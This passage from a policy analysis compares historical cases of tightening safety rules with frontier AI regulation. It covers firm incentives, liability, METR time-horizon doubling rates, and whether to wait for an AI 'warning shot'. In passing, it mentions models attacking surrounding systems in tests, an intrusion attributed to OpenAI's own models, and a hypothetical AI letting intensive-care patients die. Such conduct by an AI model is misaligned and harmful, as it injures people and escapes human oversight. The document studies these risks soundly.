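| Offshore safety code, 1991–2010 | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Train control, 1970–2008 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Responsible Care, 1990s | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | No | No |

Many of these entries are judgement calls. For the offshore code and train control, the last column describes the binding rule people were asking for, because nothing bound the laggards in the meantime.

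Nine of the ten fast cases relied on existing powers. All ten had at least a partial gatekeeper, and in all ten the stricter rule bound most of the competition. But the offshore agency and the railway regulator had the same three advantages and still waited for an accident. These conditions therefore look close to necessary and nowhere near sufficient. (They also come close to describing what a regulator is, so it would be odd if they were often missing.)

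None of the other three conditions was necessary. The reactor rules tightened for a decade without an agreed measure of risk, a cheap way to comply or any benefit to the utilities, and the lead rule took effect even though refiners fought it. Still, leading firms stood to gain little or nothing in any of the three slow cases, and each case had another obstacle. Train control looked far too expensive for the accidents it would prevent, the offshore industry could point to a good safety record, and the chemical association did not expel members.

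Thirteen well-known cases are too few to show which conditions matter most, because six yes-or-no conditions allow 64 combinations. The table is more useful as a checklist. Gene splicing and reactors deserve particular attention because they are the only two cases with no agreed measure, and both concerned accidents that had not happened. In both, the authority controlled grants or licences that the people it regulated could not do without.

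### Why firms support stricter rules, or forestall them

A rule that raises every firm's costs can still help some of them. Kennard, in *The Enemy of My Enemy*, asks why a growing number of firms lobby for climate rules that make their own production more expensive. The answer in Kennard's model is that such rules move market share towards firms that can adjust cheaply. An invented example:

A rule adds $2 to the cost of one firm's product and $10 to its rival's, and the market price rises by $6. The first firm now earns $4 more on each sale and the second earns $4 less.

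SpaceX's support for the five-year satellite limit fits this model well. A firm's interests can also change. Vormedal and Meckling (2023) argue in *How foes become allies* that businesses may shift from opposing regulation to supporting it over several rounds of policymaking. DuPont switched within three weeks in March 1988, although it had already spent years working on substitutes.

Firms that would lose from a strict law can also do part of what the law would require. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, model this as a way to keep the public from organizing. Suppose a law would be worth $100 million to the public, but campaigning for it would cost $30 million. If firms do nothing, campaigning leaves the public $70 million better off. If firms voluntarily make changes worth $75 million to the public, the law would add only $25 million, so nobody campaigns.

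In that example the public does slightly better than it would have done with the law. But that result depends on people knowing what the firms have done, and AI companies clearly identify only about a third of the changes they make to their frameworks. It also depends on a believable threat of regulation. Maxwell and his colleagues found that firms reduced toxic releases more where membership of conservation groups had grown, which they took as a sign that regulation was more likely. If AI companies conclude that no government will impose strict rules, they have one less reason to keep strict promises.

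*Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* describes experiments in which voters, activists and government officials read about voluntary environmental programmes. Even relatively modest programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek tougher laws, and the effect was strongest when every company in the industry had joined. If the same holds for AI, getting every developer to adopt a voluntary safety framework could weaken support for tougher laws.

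Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who helped refine the idea of responsible scaling policies, argued the opposite in 2023. He expected company policies to help because they would show legislators what was already possible, give companies and officials practice with the procedures, and make it respectable to say that serious precautions might be necessary. He also thought critics would get further by objecting to a specific promise than to a vague assurance. He did not think voluntary action was enough, however, and wrote that a sufficiently competent state would regulate AI immediately.

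Christiano estimated that very good, well-implemented policies might cut the risk from AI tenfold. People often quote this figure without its conditions: he was imagining international coordination to regulate AI, with trade restrictions on countries that stayed out, and he expected clear signs of dangerous abilities to appear before a catastrophe. One critic doubted that a pause of a few years could reduce the risk that much if the technical problem turned out to be very hard. Another worried that rules would adapt only to dangers that already had concrete evidence behind them.

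Events since then partly support both sides. Christiano was right that company policies would give legislators something to copy, but so far legislators have mostly copied the least demanding part, the duty to publish a plan.

### Which conditions does frontier AI meet?

Frontier AI has no agreed measure of harm. Developers can count how often a model attacks surrounding systems in tests, but nobody can count catastrophes that have not happened. Insiders struggle to tell even how much AI is speeding up research. When METR examined this at Anthropic in autumn 2026, it found that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure what to make of it.

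Frontier AI has affordable safeguards against some dangers but perhaps not others. OpenAI can monitor its models by using about a fifth more computing on the monitored work, and Anthropic found the burden of ASL-3 reasonable. But protecting a model's weights from a determined government may currently be impossible without a long pause. The gases that replaced CFCs cooled refrigerators without destroying ozone. AI has no equivalent substitute, because the abilities that make a model dangerous, such as finding flaws in software, are often the ones customers want.

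European officials have some power to tighten the rules without a new law. The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and the European Commission can also designate models below that figure as posing systemic risk. California can punish a company for breaking its own framework but can't order it to write a better one.

American courts could also tighten AI standards. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that voluntary AI standards already carry some legal force, because courts judge negligence by what is reasonable and not only by what is usual. In 1932, for example, a court held a tugboat's owner responsible for lost cargo because the boat had no working radio receiver. Few tugs carried one, but a receiver cost little compared with the cargo. A court might similarly hold an AI developer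 to the best practice in the industry, but only after somebody has suffered harm. Lawsuits improved anaesthesia because many separate injuries allowed steady correction, which a single catastrophe would not.

The European Commission is again the closest thing to a gatekeeper, because it can require a developer to withdraw a dangerous model from the European market. The developer could still train the model or use it internally elsewhere. The few companies that supply advanced chips and large data centres could in principle stop supplying a reckless developer. They have little reason to, because they would lose a major customer, whereas a browser maker that rejected a certificate lost almost nothing and protected its own users.

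Leading AI companies might gain from some strict rules and lose from others. Large companies can meet requirements for audits and published reports more easily than small ones, so these rules shift business towards the leaders, as Kennard's model would predict. But a compulsory wait before a new model can be used to help build the next one holds back whoever is in front and gives everyone else time to catch up. Anthropic and OpenAI's support for audits and published reports is therefore weak evidence that they would accept a compulsory wait, although Anthropic's chief executive has proposed one himself.

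Frontier AI clearly does not meet the last condition. No binding limit covers both American and Chinese developers, and Anthropic's remaining promises to delay a model depend explicitly on what its competitors do. The signatories of the ozone treaty addressed this problem by restricting trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out. A similar measure for AI would have to cover chips or access to models, and the countries that make the best models would have to agree on it.

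Gene splicing is probably the closest match to frontier AI among the thirteen cases. Like frontier AI, it had a forecast danger, no agreed way to measure that danger, and rivals abroad under looser rules. The main difference is that NIH funded most gene-splicing research, whereas private investors fund frontier AI and can't be expected to attach the conditions that NIH did.

### How many doublings fit into five years?

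Campos asked about a five-year period, which may be a very long time in AI. METR tracks progress by a model's time horizon, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines as how long people typically take to do the tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues estimated in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons on METR's largely software-based tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months.

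With a doubling time of 3.6 months, five years allows 16.7 doublings, or growth of about 100,000 times. Anthropic took 29 months to go from version 1 of its policy to version 3, which allows 8.1 doublings, or growth of about 270 times.

The second calculation applies a rate from late 2026 to an earlier period. METR (2026) published several other rates that January, which give quite different results.

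| Doubling time | Period it describes | Doublings in 29 months | Doublings in five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 196 days | 2019–2025 | 4.5 | 9.3 |
| 131 days | From 2023 | 6.7 | 13.9 |
| 89 days | From 2024 | 9.9 | 20.5 |
| 3.6 months (about 110 days) | November 2026 estimate | 8.1 | 16.7 |

Growth was slower before 2024, but the November rate is a little slower than METR's earlier estimate for 2024 onwards. The two estimates use different tasks, and METR warns that the choice of tasks somewhat affects the trend.

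It is safer to compare actual models. METR estimated in January that GPT-4, released six months before Anthropic's first policy, had a time horizon of about 3.5 minutes, and that Claude Opus 4.5, the most capable model in the same set of estimates, had one of 320 minutes. That is a 91-fold increase, or 6.5 doublings. The figure for Opus 4.5 could be as low as 170 minutes or as high as 729, which puts the number of doublings between about 5.6 and 7.7. The estimate of eight is somewhat high for these two models.

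The doubling time seems fairly solid. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis while allowing for errors in the estimates of how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, though a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. ErnestScribbler did not test whether the people METR timed on harder tasks were more skilled than those it timed on easier ones. If they were, the doubling time could also be wrong.

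The trend may not last. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the January figures, estimated growth at about tenfold a year and predicted that it would slow in 2026 or 2027, once companies could no longer increase one kind of training so quickly. Doubling every 3.6 months is still about tenfold growth a year, so the slowdown had not appeared by November.

A more serious objection is that test tasks are tidier than real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared extrapolations of METR's chart with data that OpenAI and Google had published about their own use of AI. The extrapolation for 1 September put the length of tasks that a model completes 80% of the time at 26.7 hours. That was 133 times OpenAI's central estimate (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). OpenAI's figure had also grown much more slowly since June than the extrapolation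 implied. Naam is partly criticising other people's extrapolations rather than METR's measurements, but the gap still matters for judging how fast AI is changing real work.

Ordinary rulemaking is badly matched to the pace of the technology. At the November rate, about 26 doublings would occur in the seven years and nine months that OSHA took on average to issue a standard, and about four in the time it took to issue its quickest rule. Between the yearly reviews that the European Code requires, there would be 3.3 doublings.

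A model that can do a task twice as long is not necessarily twice as dangerous, or even twice as capable, so it doesn't follow that safety rules must become 100,000 times stricter in five years. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no existing scale of AI ability has equal steps, as a thermometer does, so the number of doublings doesn't measure how much better a model has become. Abilities that matter for safety may also appear suddenly or level off.

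A well-written if-then commitment can also keep pace with AI progress without revision. The number of doublings matters most where nobody knows how to build the safeguard or where the policy leaves the requirements undefined, as Anthropic's largely did for its higher levels in 2023.

### Is aviation the right comparison?

Many people in the AI debate assume that governments will take substantial action only after an AI system causes a disaster, as they did with drug safety and train control. Some openly hope for a limited disaster. People who disagree usually argue that drug safety and train control are the wrong reference class, but they draw two different conclusions.

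One reply is that people may not get a second chance with AI. An air crash kills at most a few hundred people, and afterwards investigators can study the wreckage and the industry can change its procedures. If the first serious AI accident could kill everyone, or leave people unable to stop the system responsible, there may be no chance to write better rules. This is a good reason not to rely on learning from accidents, but it is not evidence that governments will act earlier, since they can neglect even an unprecedented danger.

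The more hopeful reply is that politicians will act because the danger is so large. A legislator in 1937 faced little personal risk from badly tested medicine and could wait for public anger. Uncontrolled AI would threaten the people in power too, so they might treat it like a possible war once they understood it. On this view, people are mostly inattentive or misinformed, and explanation can fix that without a disaster.

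Supporters of this reply sometimes point to nuclear weapons, whose power governments recognized before the first test. In 1946 the United States and the Soviet Union both proposed to abolish them, but they couldn't agree on the terms and built thousands more. In 1963, within a year of the Cuban missile crisis, they set up a direct line between Washington and Moscow and signed the first treaty limiting nuclear tests. Fear of a common danger was not enough to produce either agreement in the first 17 years, and a near miss seems to have helped.

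In *The myth of AI "warning shots" as cavalry* (2025), Holly Elmore, founder of the campaign group PauseAI US, argues on different grounds against the habit of waiting for an accident. She considers it callous to hope for a disaster and also thinks it would not work. In her view, an event serves as a warning only if people already know what it would mean, can recognize it quickly and can see what to do next.

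Elmore gives the example of an AI system that controls intensive care machines and decides to let several thousand patients die. Hospitals would report the deaths one at a time and blame a power cut or a faulty software update. By the time investigators found the cause, most people would have settled on another explanation or lost interest. Elmore concludes that campaigners should be persuading people now, whether or not they expect a warning shot.

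The writer Gwern, quoted in the discussion under Elmore's essay, adds that people conclude that an event was a warning shot rather than observe it. By definition nothing very bad has happened, so one person can call it a close call and another can say the danger was exaggerated. If the second view wins repeatedly, people get used to the failures. OpenAI's handling of the warnings it had before the July intrusion fits this pattern fairly well.

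The July intrusion went better than Elmore's scenario. OpenAI identified its own models within days, and researchers had long described this kind of failure. But no one outside the company had an obvious next step. The older cases support her on this point too, since the offshore and railway rules followed their accidents quickly only because officials or legislators had already drafted them.

International agreements follow a similar pattern. Within five months of the Chernobyl reactor explosion in April 1986, governments adopted two binding conventions, one on warning other countries of a nuclear accident and one on helping them deal with it. They had an established nuclear agency to do the drafting, fallout had crossed their borders, and the Soviet Union had plainly failed to warn its neighbours. The 2011 Fukushima accident had the same top severity rating, and the same agency coordinated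 the response, but it led only to a non-binding plan. AI has no comparable agency, and tracing harm to a particular model may be much harder than tracing fallout to a reactor.

Neither reference class fits frontier AI well enough to settle the question. The accident-driven cases are a fair guide to how legislatures behave when an industry resists and the public isn't paying attention, but not to what will happen if AI companies themselves ask for limits or if harm appears gradually in many small incidents.

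### Design options, and the objection to each

Legislators could schedule reviews of AI safety standards, as they did for the ozone treaty and American air-quality limits. But a scheduled review does not have to tighten anything, and reviews of the limit on ground-level ozone have cut it only slightly. Whoever sets the dates for AI would also have to guess how fast the models will improve. A company or regulator could instead start a review whenever a model passes a set level on a capability test, but then everyone with an interest in delay would argue about the test.

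An adjustment clause like the ozone treaty's would go further by letting a qualified majority tighten an existing limit for everyone within months. But the treaty's clause covers only chemicals already on its list, and AI keeps producing new kinds of danger. Governments would also first have to agree on what quantity to limit, and a country that leads in AI has little reason to let others outvote it.

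Companies weakened most of the existing promises they changed, which is an argument for a rule against loosening. American drinking-water law already has such a rule, and it has made the PFAS limits hard to withdraw. But early rules are often wrong. A strict rule against loosening would have stopped NIH from moving routine gene splicing out of its most secure laboratories, which was the right decision. Companies will also promise less if they can never withdraw a promise. A milder rule would allow loosening only after an outside reviewer had seen the evidence and published an opinion, although, judging by Anthropic's redactions, the public might learn little from it.

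Kierans and colleagues suggest rewarding good practice with certification tied to a cap on liability. The model is the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which limits what the American nuclear industry must pay after an accident. A developer that documented its safety decisions and passed an independent audit would know the most it could lose in court. But as they acknowledge, victims or taxpayers would bear any damage above the cap. Developers would also look for the most lenient auditor, much as critics feared under Anthropic's draft bill.

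Finally, officials could draft strict rules now and keep them ready for the next incident. This would cost little and could save years, as it did for the offshore safety rule. But rules drafted in advance may fit the next accident badly, as the reactor rules of the 1970s did at Three Mile Island.
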